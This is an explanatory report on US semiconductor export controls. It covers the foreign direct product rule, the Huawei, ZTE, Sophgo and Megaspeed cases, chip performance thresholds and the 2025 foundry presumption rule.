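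The Dimensity 800 is a 7 nm processor that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, sold to several phone makers, including Huawei. TSMC made it on much the same kinds of machines, but MediaTek had designed it, so the May text did not apply and Huawei could keep buying it. Under the August text, MediaTek needed a licence to sell the chip to Huawei. TSMC also needed a licence for any wafers it knew were for Huawei's phones, unless it could rely on MediaTek's licence.

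Neither chip had much chance of a licence, because BIS reviewed applications to supply Huawei under a presumption of denial. The August text made an exception for products that could support only telecoms equipment below 5G, and BIS would consider those case by case. The Kirin 9000 and the Dimensity 800 were both for 5G phones. A similar MediaTek processor for 4G phones would have had a better chance.

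The suppliers of off-the-shelf chips also had less time to adjust than TSMC. TSMC had about four months, because it could deliver Huawei-designed chips until 14 September if it had started making them before 15 May. The same deadline applied to the chips that BIS added in August, so their makers had four weeks. One company asked for an extension to November to match a realistic production cycle, and BIS refused.

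BIS also rejected two proposals to narrow the rule. An industry association asked it to exempt older technology, such as radio and signal-conversion chips made at 28, 65 and 130 nm, which the association considered much less important for security. BIS replied that the government needed to review every transaction. Another commenter suggested licensing American companies to sell Huawei ordinary chips to replace the ones it could no longer design for itself, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for those sales too. Because it covers older and ordinary chips, the Huawei version of the rule is closer to an embargo on one company than to a control on sensitive technology.

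BIS could rewrite the rule in three months because US law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and collect comments first. It put the May text into effect at once, asked for comments afterwards and received 11.

### Versions for advanced chips and chipmaking machines

BIS has since reused the same structure many times, including against Russia in 2022. Each version combines a list of US inputs, a range of products and a set of destinations or buyers. The versions that matter most for chips are these:

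| Version | US input that triggers it | Products covered | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security (older version) | Technology or software that requires a written assurance, or a plant based on such technology | Goods under national security controls | Certain country groups, including China |
| Footnote 1, 2020 | 16 listed kinds of technology and software, or equipment made with them | Any product | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
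| Advanced computing, October 2022 | 19 listed kinds, or equipment made with them | Chips and computers above a performance threshold, and the technology to make them | China and Macau at first, more countries from 2023 |
| Supercomputer, October 2022 | 18 listed kinds, or equipment made with them | Any product | Supercomputers in China or Macau, and parts for them |
| Footnote 4, October 2022 | A similar list, or equipment made with it | Any product | Listed organisations, mainly in advanced computing |
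| Chip equipment, December 2024 | Listed chipmaking technology or software, equipment made with it, or a component made on such equipment | Certain advanced chipmaking machines | Macau and Country Group D:5 |
| Footnote 5, December 2024 | Much the same as for chip equipment | Many other chipmaking machines and parts | Listed companies linked to advanced chip production |

The footnotes are labels on the Entity List. An ordinary listing affects only goods already subject to the EAR, while a footnote also covers foreign-made goods. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes footnote 4 as a reuse of the approach BIS developed for Huawei. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that BIS gave this footnote to the 13 Chinese organisations it listed in October 2023 for developing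 advanced chips, so foundries need a licence to send them chips.

Under the advanced-computing version of the rule, a foundry in Taiwan needs a licence to send a sufficiently fast chip to any buyer in China, whether or not the buyer is named on a list. This version also covers certain technology that a company headquartered in China develops for making a controlled chip. US law can therefore apply when a Chinese designer sends its production files to TSMC, before TSMC has made anything.

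BIS later widened the reach of this version of the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that since November 2023 BIS has also required a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS rewrote this version again in its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, but announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce some of the new requirements.

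The 2025 foundry rule builds on the advanced-computing version of the foreign direct product rule, which covers the chips that a foundry must presume to be controlled. This presumption would have no force in Taiwan or South Korea if the foreign direct product rule did not already apply there. The presumption is now harder to overcome, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

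The December 2024 versions also protect the cutoff by making it harder for Chinese foundries to buy the machines they would need to replace TSMC. BIS had found that Chinese companies were still buying machines made outside the United States with American technology or with components that depended on it, so it extended the rule to machines that contain such a component. For example, an etching machine that a Singaporean company designs and builds without American parts can still come under US law if it contains a control chip that a Taiwanese foundry made on a qualifying US-derived tool. BIS told sellers to treat any chip in a listed machine as a warning sign that the rule applied.

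BIS also closed a gap in the content test for these machines. If a covered machine contains even one US-made chip of a listed type, it is controlled no matter how small its share of US content. The chip-equipment version of the rule covers sales of certain advanced machines to any buyer in China, while the footnote 5 version covers a wider range of equipment but only for named companies. Both versions exclude some allied countries with their own export controls.

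BIS was less strict about footnote 5 licences than about Huawei's. Unless a company's listing provides otherwise, BIS reviews applications case by case when a foreign-made machine that needs no licence can do the same job. Refusing a licence in that situation would mostly transfer the sale to a competitor.

### The objection from international law

A state can normally make laws for its own territory and nationals. When TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, neither the place nor the companies are American. Critics therefore argue that the United States has no right to regulate the sale, and that a chipmaking machine does not stay under American law forever because an American company built it.

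In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop the construction of a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe with a ban that covered foreign subsidiaries of American companies and foreign firms that made equipment under American technology licences. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so their American origin could not give the United States authority over the people who held them abroad. In September, a Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite the ban. The court found no basis in international law for applying the ban to the company. The administration lifted the sanctions in November.

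The United States answers its critics by pointing to the origin of the technology and to security. In its December 2024 rule, BIS argues that it already restricts sales of certain machines from the United States, so the same restrictions should apply to machines made abroad that depend on US technology. It adds that each version of the rule covers only specific combinations of products, destinations, users and uses. BIS also cites the Export Control Reform Act, which covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The Act settles the question in American law at most, because the critics dispute whether the United States has jurisdiction over these foreign-made items at all.

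International law gives the United States some support, because the protective principle lets a state regulate some conduct abroad that threatens its security. That principle justifies controls on a chip for a weapons laboratory's supercomputer much better than controls on a 130 nm radio chip for a Huawei phone, but BIS refused to exempt the radio chip.

Defenders also argue that a country free to refuse to sell a machine may attach conditions to the sale. This argument is fairly strong for new machines and spare parts, whose buyers know the conditions. It is weaker for the many machines TSMC bought before May 2020, because no such condition applied to chips for Huawei at the time. Under the older version of the rule, the United States could at least point to a written assurance, but the Huawei version applies even if the foundry never promised anything.

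No international court has ruled on the foreign direct product rule. Foundries follow it mainly because they need American machines and customers, and BIS can cut off their access to US goods without having to act in Taiwan. China has tried to discourage compliance. Rules its commerce ministry issued in January 2021 let the government forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustifiably extraterritorial. If someone obeys such a law anyway, Chinese companies can sue for their losses.

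China then weakened its own legal objection by announcing a similar rule in October 2025. Some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if they contained even 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, or if their makers had used Chinese rare-earth technology. The design closely followed the American content and direct product tests. China suspended the measure a month later.

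## Why governments wait before cutting a firm off

BIS can rewrite the foreign direct product rule within months, yet TSMC kept supplying Huawei for sixteen months after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The November 2026 rule came more than a year after officials began pressing the Commerce Department to act against a suspected route for restricted chips into China. Both delays were due more to trade negotiations, lost sales and disputes between departments than to drafting the rules.

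### The ZTE ban of 2018

ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival of Huawei, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to shipping American equipment to Iran. The settlement included a seven-year ban on ZTE's access to American goods, which BIS suspended. BIS activated the ban in April 2018, after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible and had paid them bonuses. ZTE could not build its phones and network equipment without American parts, and on 9 May it announced that its main operations had stopped.

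Four days later, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were working to get ZTE back into business, because China was losing too many jobs. He then linked the matter to the trade deal the two countries were negotiating. In June, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and spend ten years under compliance monitors chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July. The Senate had voted to restore it, but Congress dropped that provision from the final defence bill.

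The ban began as a penalty for breaking a settlement, but Trump made it negotiable. BIS got stricter terms than in 2017 in exchange for lifting the ban. The reversal also gave Beijing good reason to think that the president might lift a restriction on a single company if China asked for it in trade talks.

### From Huawei's listing to the loss of TSMC

BIS listed Huawei six days after the United States raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods because trade talks had stalled. *Commerce Department's New Export-Related Restrictions Inhibit Semiconductor Design* (2020), a memo the law firm Skadden wrote three days after the May 2020 rule, gives many of the dates.

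| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates on the Entity List |
| 20 May 2019 | BIS issues a 90-day temporary general licence |
| 29 June 2019 | Trump and Xi agree to resume trade talks; Trump says US companies may sell Huawei some goods |
| August 2019 | BIS extends the temporary licence and lists 46 more affiliates |
| November 2019 | BIS extends the temporary licence again |
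| 15 January 2020 | The United States and China sign the "Phase 1" trade deal |
| February–March 2020 | BIS extends the temporary licence twice more |
| 15 May 2020 | BIS issues its rule on Huawei's chip designs and extends the temporary licence for the last time |
| 13 August 2020 | The temporary licence expires |
| 17 August 2020 | BIS widens the rule to chips from any designer |
| 14 September 2020 | The allowance for chips already in production ends |

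The temporary licence let companies maintain networks that already used Huawei equipment, send software updates to phones already on sale and tell Huawei about security flaws. Some rural American telephone companies relied on Huawei equipment, so an immediate ban would have hurt their customers. Each extension by BIS gave these operators a few more weeks or months to find replacements.

Huawei kept TSMC as its foundry because TSMC's chips were generally outside US rules until May 2020. These extensions were not the reason, since TSMC did not need the temporary licence, which did not cover chips for new products anyway.

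### Trade talks, lost sales and divided departments

The reasons for the delay were diplomatic, economic, legal and bureaucratic. The clearest evidence of a diplomatic reason came from Trump himself. A week after the listing, he called Huawei very dangerous from a security standpoint but said it might be included in a trade deal. John Bolton, his national security adviser until September 2019, wrote in a 2020 memoir that Trump had offered to reverse the criminal prosecution of Huawei if that would help the deal. Bolton had left on bad terms, but his account fits what Trump said in public.

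The Phase 1 deal committed China to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, none of which it bought, according to the trade economist Chad Bown. BIS did not extend its control over TSMC during the negotiations, but did so four months after the two sides signed the deal. By then the pandemic had soured relations, and the day before the new rule, Trump said he did not want to speak to Xi. The timing suggests that the talks delayed the rule, though other obstacles also disappeared in the same months.

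American officials also had to consider retaliation. Skadden warned that China might put major US companies on a list of "unreliable entities", restrict purchases from them or investigate them. China published rules for such a list five days after the cutoff, but named no companies until February 2023, when it listed two American arms makers over sales to Taiwan. The threat may still have delayed the rule, because officials could not know in 2019 how mild the response would be.

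The main economic worry was lost sales. Huawei bought about $11 billion worth of goods from American companies in 2018, and chipmakers fund research from such sales. Boston Consulting Group estimated in March 2020 that a complete ban on chip sales to China would eventually cost the American industry 37% of its revenue. Such a ban would go far beyond Huawei, but the estimate helps explain why the industry resisted wider controls. Some American chipmakers resumed sales to Huawei in mid-2019, after concluding that the listing did not cover products they made abroad.

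The Defense Department shared this concern. According to press reports, in January 2020 it objected on security grounds to a Commerce proposal to cut the threshold for American content in sales to Huawei from 25% to 10%. The department depends on a healthy American chip industry, and its officials feared that lower sales would leave chipmakers with less to spend on research. Commerce withdrew the proposal.

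The legal obstacles were modest. BIS had to write a rule that covered TSMC's factories without restricting the many American designers who also use them. Its first version left gaps, which BIS closed in three months.

Many departments had a say, which caused delay. Skadden understood that broader changes had not gained enough support in other agencies, "notably the Department of Defense", or in the White House. BIS made much broader changes that August, so the opposition evidently did not last.

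### Pressure on TSMC and the Arizona factory

TSMC had commercial reasons to keep Huawei as a customer. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Caught in the Crossfire as US Renews Focus on Huawei* (2020) estimates that Huawei accounted for 10–15% of TSMC's business in 2019. Huawei had also been the first customer to order chips at 16 nm and was a key early customer at 7 nm and 5 nm. Early customers help pay for a new process, and their products give engineers a chance to find its faults. Counterpoint Research expected other phone makers to replace much of the lost orders, but thought TSMC would miss Huawei as a development partner.

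Besides changing the law, American officials urged Taiwan's government to limit TSMC's sales to Huawei, according to press reports in November 2019. Those sales were legal at the time, and TSMC said it had received no such request. Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons, so it could not easily ignore Washington. But an informal restriction would have forced TSMC to give up a major customer without being able to tell it that the law required this.

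TSMC announced its first Arizona factory on 15 May 2020, the day BIS issued the Huawei rule. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the factory would strengthen US national security, according to Silicon Republic's *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions* (2020).

The shared date could suggest that TSMC offered the factory in return for lenient treatment. Some coordination is plausible, because a project of this size takes months to negotiate and both governments knew that a rule on Huawei was likely. Skadden, however, saw no connection and introduced the investment with the word "unrelatedly". If TSMC hoped the factory would protect its sales to Huawei, it was disappointed. TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Huawei by 18 May, according to a Nikkei report cited by Silicon Republic, and the August version of the rule was stricter than the May one.

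### Stockpiles and orderly withdrawal

The 120-day allowance in the May 2020 rule let foundries finish chips already in production for Huawei. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, and packaging adds a few weeks, so a foundry could finish and ship even a wafer it had just started. Counterpoint Research says the allowance was meant to prevent immediate harm to foreign foundries that used American machines.

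Scrapping these wafers would have cost TSMC a lot of money and gained the United States little. They carried Huawei's own designs, so TSMC could not have sold them to anyone else. Huawei could not place new orders under the allowance, so during the four months it could stockpile only chips already on the production line.

Huawei had much more opportunity to stockpile in the year before the rule. Its inventories of all kinds rose by 73% during 2019, to 167 billion yuan, or about $24 billion. Counterpoint Research attributes part of its large share of TSMC's business that year to urgent orders in response to the trade war. TSMC's accounts give a rough limit on how many chips Huawei could have stored. Its second-largest customer, generally taken to be Huawei, rose from 8% of its revenue in 2018 to 14% in 2019:

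2018: 8% × $34.2 billion ≈ $2.7 billion

2019: 14% × $34.6 billion ≈ $4.8 billion

If Huawei had stored everything it bought above the 2018 level, it would have ended 2019 with $2.1 billion of chips, about five months' supply at the 2019 rate. The real stockpile was probably smaller, because Huawei sold more phones in 2019 and moved to more expensive 7 nm chips. Purchases in early 2020 could have added to it.

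Such a stockpile gives the firm time, but it loses value as newer chips appear. AI chips lose value quickly, and so do phone processors, because phone makers release new models every year. Stored chips are more useful for network equipment, because a base station stays in service much longer and its buyer may care more about reliability than about having the latest processor.

A long warning also encourages the targeted firm and its government to invest in substitutes while supplies are still arriving. In the week of the May 2020 rule, Chinese state funds put $2.2 billion into an SMIC factory, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Silicon Republic. China would probably have supported SMIC anyway, but an early threat gave it more time and more reason to do so.

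Governments wait partly in the hope that allies and companies will accept a restriction more readily if they have time to prepare. TSMC's quick compliance in May 2020 is consistent with this. But Britain responded more to the restriction itself than to the months of American lobbying that preceded it. It admitted Huawei to parts of its 5G network in January 2020 despite that lobbying, then decided on a ban in July after concluding that the May rule had made Huawei's supplies less reliable.

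The 120-day allowance was therefore much easier to justify than the twelve months of delay before it. A government can announce a cutoff and, on the same day, give a foundry time to finish the wafers it has started so that they aren't wasted. Most of the earlier delay served other purposes, such as the trade deal, and it gave Huawei time to buy chips it could foresee losing access to.

### The truce with China and the wait for the November 2026 rule

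Before November 2026, a seller needed a US licence to ship a restricted chip to China, but a Chinese company could generally rent the use of one in Malaysia. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill in 2025 to restrict this remote access, and the House passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Meanwhile, the administration was trying to preserve a trade truce with China, under which BIS had suspended a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in November 2025. Trump expected to meet Xi in November 2026, for the third time that year.

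The dispute centred on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that bought Nvidia chips and sold computing power to Chinese customers. According to *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources (Curi and Caputo, 2026), White House and intelligence officials pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act against the company from autumn 2025. The sources said he resisted because he feared escalating the trade war. BIS had added no companies to the Entity List for more than a year, according to the same report.

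Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed part of this on the record, saying that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed "for months", but that Commerce "has the pen" (Associated Press, *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China*, 2026). Bessent and Lutnick had competed for the job of Treasury secretary and later clashed over trade, so neither side's account is neutral. Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed at a White House meeting on 5 November, as Axios reported.

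Trump also gave some support to the diplomatic explanation. ABC News reports that he suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and that he said he understood both sides. Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motive, but his comments show that he considered it reasonable.

Lost sales may have mattered too. Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, relays a New York Times report about a $7 billion deal for the American company Oracle to lease chips to China's Tencent. When officials discussed cancelling the deal, Lutnick's deputy Jeffrey Kessler reportedly told them that Lutnick objected because cancellation would stop a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

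The law allowed BIS to list Megaspeed without waiting for proof, as long as specific facts gave it reasonable cause to believe that the company posed a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. The committee that decides on listings includes Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and it can add a company by majority vote, so Commerce has no formal veto. But Commerce chairs the committee and BIS publishes the listings. Bessent's phrase about the pen suggests that this control over procedure mattered more than the voting rule.

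### What the Megaspeed affair has and has not established

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) discusses a November 2026 rule intended to close a loophole in AI chip restrictions.

The most serious allegations remain unproved:

| Allegation | What officials or the parties have said |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China | The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
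| The businesswoman was a Chinese spy | US officials reportedly suspect it; the Justice Department had reached no conclusion by mid-November; Beijing rejects the claim |
| She broke the law in Singapore | Singapore's authorities found insufficient evidence of a crime, though they suspected her of playing down her role at Megaspeed |
| Huang acted unlawfully | Trump says the attorney general confirmed that the government has no evidence of this |
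| Commerce protected Megaspeed | Commerce and Justice say they have been investigating the company together |

The largest figure in circulation comes from The Information, which reported, according to Rogelberg, that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over two years. Megaspeed says such claims are unsupported by verifiable evidence and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Its total assets grew about 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). Rapid growth can justify an investigation, but a cloud company buying AI servers in 2024 could also have grown quickly and legally.

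The New York Times and the government give conflicting accounts of the Megaspeed investigation. The Times reported that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation into the company after Nvidia intervened. In a joint statement, Commerce and Justice say that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's police in June, before Justice took the lead. Both could be partly true, since Commerce might have stopped its own work while the criminal case continued.

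The attorney general's assurance concerns Huang personally, and the public learned of it from a president who wanted him back. Huamani and Madhani (2026) report in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that the criminal investigation of Megaspeed and several congressional inquiries were continuing. Huang told members of Congress on 1 December that he did not believe the woman was a spy, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

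BIS added Megaspeed and six other organisations to the Entity List on the day of Huang's reinstatement. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). This wording matches the legal test for a listing, which is much weaker than a finding of guilt. Commerce and Justice say Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, so the BIS listing probably had little effect on Nvidia's direct sales to the company.

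### A Commerce rule written by the Treasury

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new rule on 15 November, a week after Huang's admission and three days after his resignation, though the text is dated 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's term for AI, says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. Commerce normally writes and issues export controls itself, and BIS rarely credits another department with the drafting.

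The credit line suggests that the White House had taken the decision away from Lutnick, or at least wanted to look as if it had. Commerce might also have wanted to distance itself from a rule that could upset China and American exporters. The Treasury could write the rule but still needed Commerce's legal authority to issue it.

The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. The rule covers remote access, diversion through third countries and foundry orders, and officials probably didn't devise all of it in a week. Bessent had also reportedly challenged Lutnick three days before Huang's admission, so the internal dispute was already escalating. Congress was pressing for tougher controls, and the scandal made further delay harder for Commerce to defend.

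The BIS press release doesn't mention foundries, and the Megaspeed allegations have little to do with them. TSMC lawfully made the chips for Nvidia, an American designer, and the alleged diversion happened after the sale. The affair is therefore a direct reason for the provisions on remote access and diversion, but not for new limits on what Chinese designers can order from TSMC and Samsung. Officials may have had the foundry provisions ready and used the opportunity to issue them, though nobody in government has publicly explained how they ended up in the rule.

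Trump left for Asia the day after the announcement, and his meeting with Xi was still to come. The administration had decided the truce could survive this restriction, but it remained cautious. On 20 November, Bessent said no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips to China were needed (Associated Press, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Lutnick is due to give the Senate Banking Committee a sworn interview about Nvidia on 17 December (Stanciuc, *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December*, 2026).

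## From named companies to a presumption about every advanced chip

Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, a Chinese designer of processors for servers and supercomputers, was an ordinary customer of TSMC until April 2021. The Washington Post then reported that Phytium's chips ran in a supercomputer at a military-run Chinese research centre that simulates hypersonic flight. The next day, BIS added Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List.

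The listing gave BIS little legal power over TSMC. It had no footnote, so it covered only goods already subject to US rules, and chips made in Taiwan generally were not. TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from Phytium anyway, as did Alchip, a Taiwanese firm that prepared Phytium's designs for production and had earned 39% of its 2020 revenue from the company. BIS closed this gap in October 2022 by giving Phytium and 27 other listed organisations the footnote 4 label, which extends a listing's restrictions to foreign-made chips.

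Biren, a Shanghai start-up, announced an AI processor called the BR100 in August 2022, with 77 billion transistors made on TSMC's 7 nm process. Bloomberg reported that October that TSMC had suspended the work, though it had not yet determined whether the chip exceeded BIS's new performance threshold. BIS did not list Biren until October 2023, so for a year Biren's access to TSMC depended on whether TSMC judged that its chips exceeded the threshold.

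Officials can list a company only after they have noticed it, gathered evidence and agreed to act. Phytium had been using Taiwanese factories for years before officials listed it. A listing also doesn't stop a new company from placing the same order under another name.

### The performance thresholds of 2022 and 2023

A performance threshold needs no names. In October 2022, BIS began to require a licence for a chip going to China if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The score is calculated like this:

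score = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the arithmetic in an AI model. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, can do 156 trillion of them a second with 16-bit numbers:

2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 needed a licence because its connection also reached 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had the same processing score but a connection of 400 gigabytes a second. Biren reportedly lowered the connection speed it advertised for the BR100 from 640 to 576 gigabytes a second.

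BIS dropped the connection test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A score of 4,800 is now enough on its own. BIS also added a density test, which divides the score by the chip's area, so that buyers could not get around the rule by linking many smaller chips. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 falls into the strictest category if it reaches 5.92 points per square millimetre. The A100, at 826 square millimetres, has a density of 6.04. Chips that score below 4,800 are exempt if they are not designed or marketed for data centres, so most phone processors need no licence.

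### The Sophgo case

In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier, alerted the US government and halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

Estimates of the number of dies run into the millions. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials put the number at more than two million, all of which Huawei already had. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated almost three million. In a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* (August 2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called Sophgo a front company for Huawei and wrote of "millions" of dies. TSMC has not published a count.

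Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two of these dies. Two million dies would make a million processors, or about 750,000 if a quarter failed during packaging, as CSIS estimated. Three million dies would make about 1.1 million at the same failure rate. A single undetected customer may have supplied Huawei with dies for more AI processors than Huawei could have made at home in the same period.

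BIS first responded with a letter that, according to Reuters, ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nm or below to Chinese customers from 11 November 2024. US rules let BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it directly, without publishing a rule. A letter works quickly and doesn't require BIS to identify the customers, but it binds only the company that receives it, so another foundry could still have accepted the orders. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

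Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transactions, so a fine of $1 billion would require at least $500 million in unlicensed sales. BIS could argue that TSMC had reason to know Huawei was involved. It could also argue that the dies exceeded the performance threshold, in which case TSMC needed a licence to send them to any customer in China. The second argument would require BIS to show how a bare die would perform after someone else had packaged it. BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty or settlement since the Reuters report.

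### What a foundry can see

A foundry receives a layout, the set of patterns it has to print on each layer of the chip. It can measure the chip's area and knows the process node. But the legal restrictions depend on the chip's performance, its use and its real buyer, none of which appears in the layout.

Performance depends partly on the clock speed, which the designer can change after manufacture. Suppose a chip has 100,000 units that each complete one 16-bit multiply-accumulate operation per clock cycle:

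At 1.0 GHz: 2 × 100 × 16 = 3,200

At 1.5 GHz: 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800

The same layout reaches the 4,800 threshold only at the higher speed. A foundry could estimate the design's maximum speed, but BIS accepts that a design file can be hard to interpret even when the contract lets the foundry analyse it.

A foundry cannot easily tell a chip's use from its layout, because the same arithmetic can serve a car's cameras or an AI server. It can check company registers and addresses to identify the buyer, but these do not show who will receive the chips after packaging. TSMC warned investors in its annual report for 2024 that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final products and their users.

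BIS had given foundries a numerical warning sign in October 2023. If a product combined more than 50 billion transistors with HBM, the foundry had to assume that it probably needed a licence and investigate, whatever the customer said. BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance threshold, and the warning sign did not cover those.

### The presumption of January 2025

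The 2025 foundry rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to ship an advanced chip. It applies to logic chips made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors at any node. A foundry or packaging firm must presume that such a chip exceeds the performance threshold and is for data centres. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, with compliance required from 31 January.

The presumption is about the chip, so it does not by itself create a need for a licence everywhere. Whether the foundry needs one still depends on the destination and on who owns the buyer. The foundry can overcome the presumption if someone BIS trusts vouches for the chip:

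| Route past the presumption | Who vouches | What they confirm | Available to a designer with a Chinese parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | A designer that BIS has vetted and listed | The chip's processing score and density | No |
| Authorised designer | An unlisted designer based in Taiwan or certain allied countries | The chip's processing score and density | No |
| Foundry's own check | The foundry, if it packages the chip outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | Transistor count and, for the higher limits, no HBM | Until 19 November 2026 |
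| Packaging firm's check | A packaging firm that BIS has vetted and listed | The same as for the foundry's own check | Until 19 November 2026 |

BIS began with 33 approved designers, mostly American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple. The few foreign ones included MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Sony of Japan and Infineon of Germany. An approved company's chips are still subject to export controls. Nvidia's fastest processors still need a licence for China, but a foundry may accept Nvidia's word that a slower one does not. A standing exception also lets approved designers' controlled chips move between foundries and packaging firms outside the arms-embargoed countries. The November 2026 rule kept this exception, according to Morrison Foerster.

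To join the list, a designer applies to a committee of several US departments. The committee considers the company's compliance record, its relationships with other companies, its ability to prevent diversion and the export controls of its home country. Companies with a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country cannot apply because, BIS argues, those governments could put heavy pressure on them to give foundries false information. A rejected applicant faces no new restriction, so applying carries little risk.

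The checks by foundries and packaging firms depend on whether the final package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors across all its dies. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, though BIS's explanation of the rule gives no figure for 2028. BIS probably scheduled these increases because ordinary chips gain transistors with each generation.

Nobody has to count the transistors. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that its process can fit in a square millimetre. TSMC's 7 nm process can fit about 91 million, so the A100 would have an official count of:

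826 × 91 million ≈ 75 billion

Nvidia puts the actual number at 54 billion transistors. The official count is too high for most chips because no design fills its whole area at maximum density, but a foundry can calculate it without opening the design file, and a customer cannot lower it by describing the chip differently.

The limit is still only a rough guide to performance. At 7 nm, a limit of 30 billion transistors allows about 330 square millimetres of silicon. A data-centre chip that matched the A100's performance density of 6.04 would reach the 1,600-point mark at 265 square millimetres, or about 24 billion transistors. So a chip could pass the transistor check and still exceed the performance threshold. The foundry would still need a licence if it knew the chip's real performance, but it struggles to find that out.

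BIS approved 24 companies to do the packaging check, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Amkor. The trade press reported that TSMC told Chinese designers in early 2025 that it would hold chips at 16 nm and below unless an approved firm packaged them. Chinese designers could therefore keep using advanced nodes for smaller chips, but had to change packaging firms if theirs was not approved.

Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers. The reports give the designer's name and address, the products and the number sold. Each comes with a vetting form that includes checks on whether the designer is a genuine business, whether any party is on a US restriction list, whether a freight company is the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If the foundry cannot resolve a suspicious answer, it must investigate before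 it ships. BIS put this duty on foundries because there are so few of them.

### A moving deadline and doubts about enforcement

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Until 13 April 2026, any designer qualified if it was based in Taiwan or one of the allied countries, had no parent in an arms-embargoed country and agreed to supply the information for the reports. After that date, a designer also had to apply for approved status to qualify, and its authorised status would end 180 days after it applied.

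A week before the deadline, BIS extended it to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). Companies apply by requesting an official opinion, and BIS expected the extension to produce 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

The 180-day limit could penalise designers that apply early. If BIS counts from the date of application, a company that applies on 1 August 2026 loses its status on 28 January 2027, while one that applies on 31 December 2026 keeps it until 29 June 2027. A company that has done what BIS asked but is still waiting for a decision when its status expires would have to rely on the packaging checks or obtain a licence where one is required.

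There was also some doubt about whether the foundry rule was in force. Tom's Hardware reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but Morrison Foerster describes that announcement as covering the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS extended a deadline in the foundry rule a year later, which it is unlikely to have done if it had abandoned the rule.

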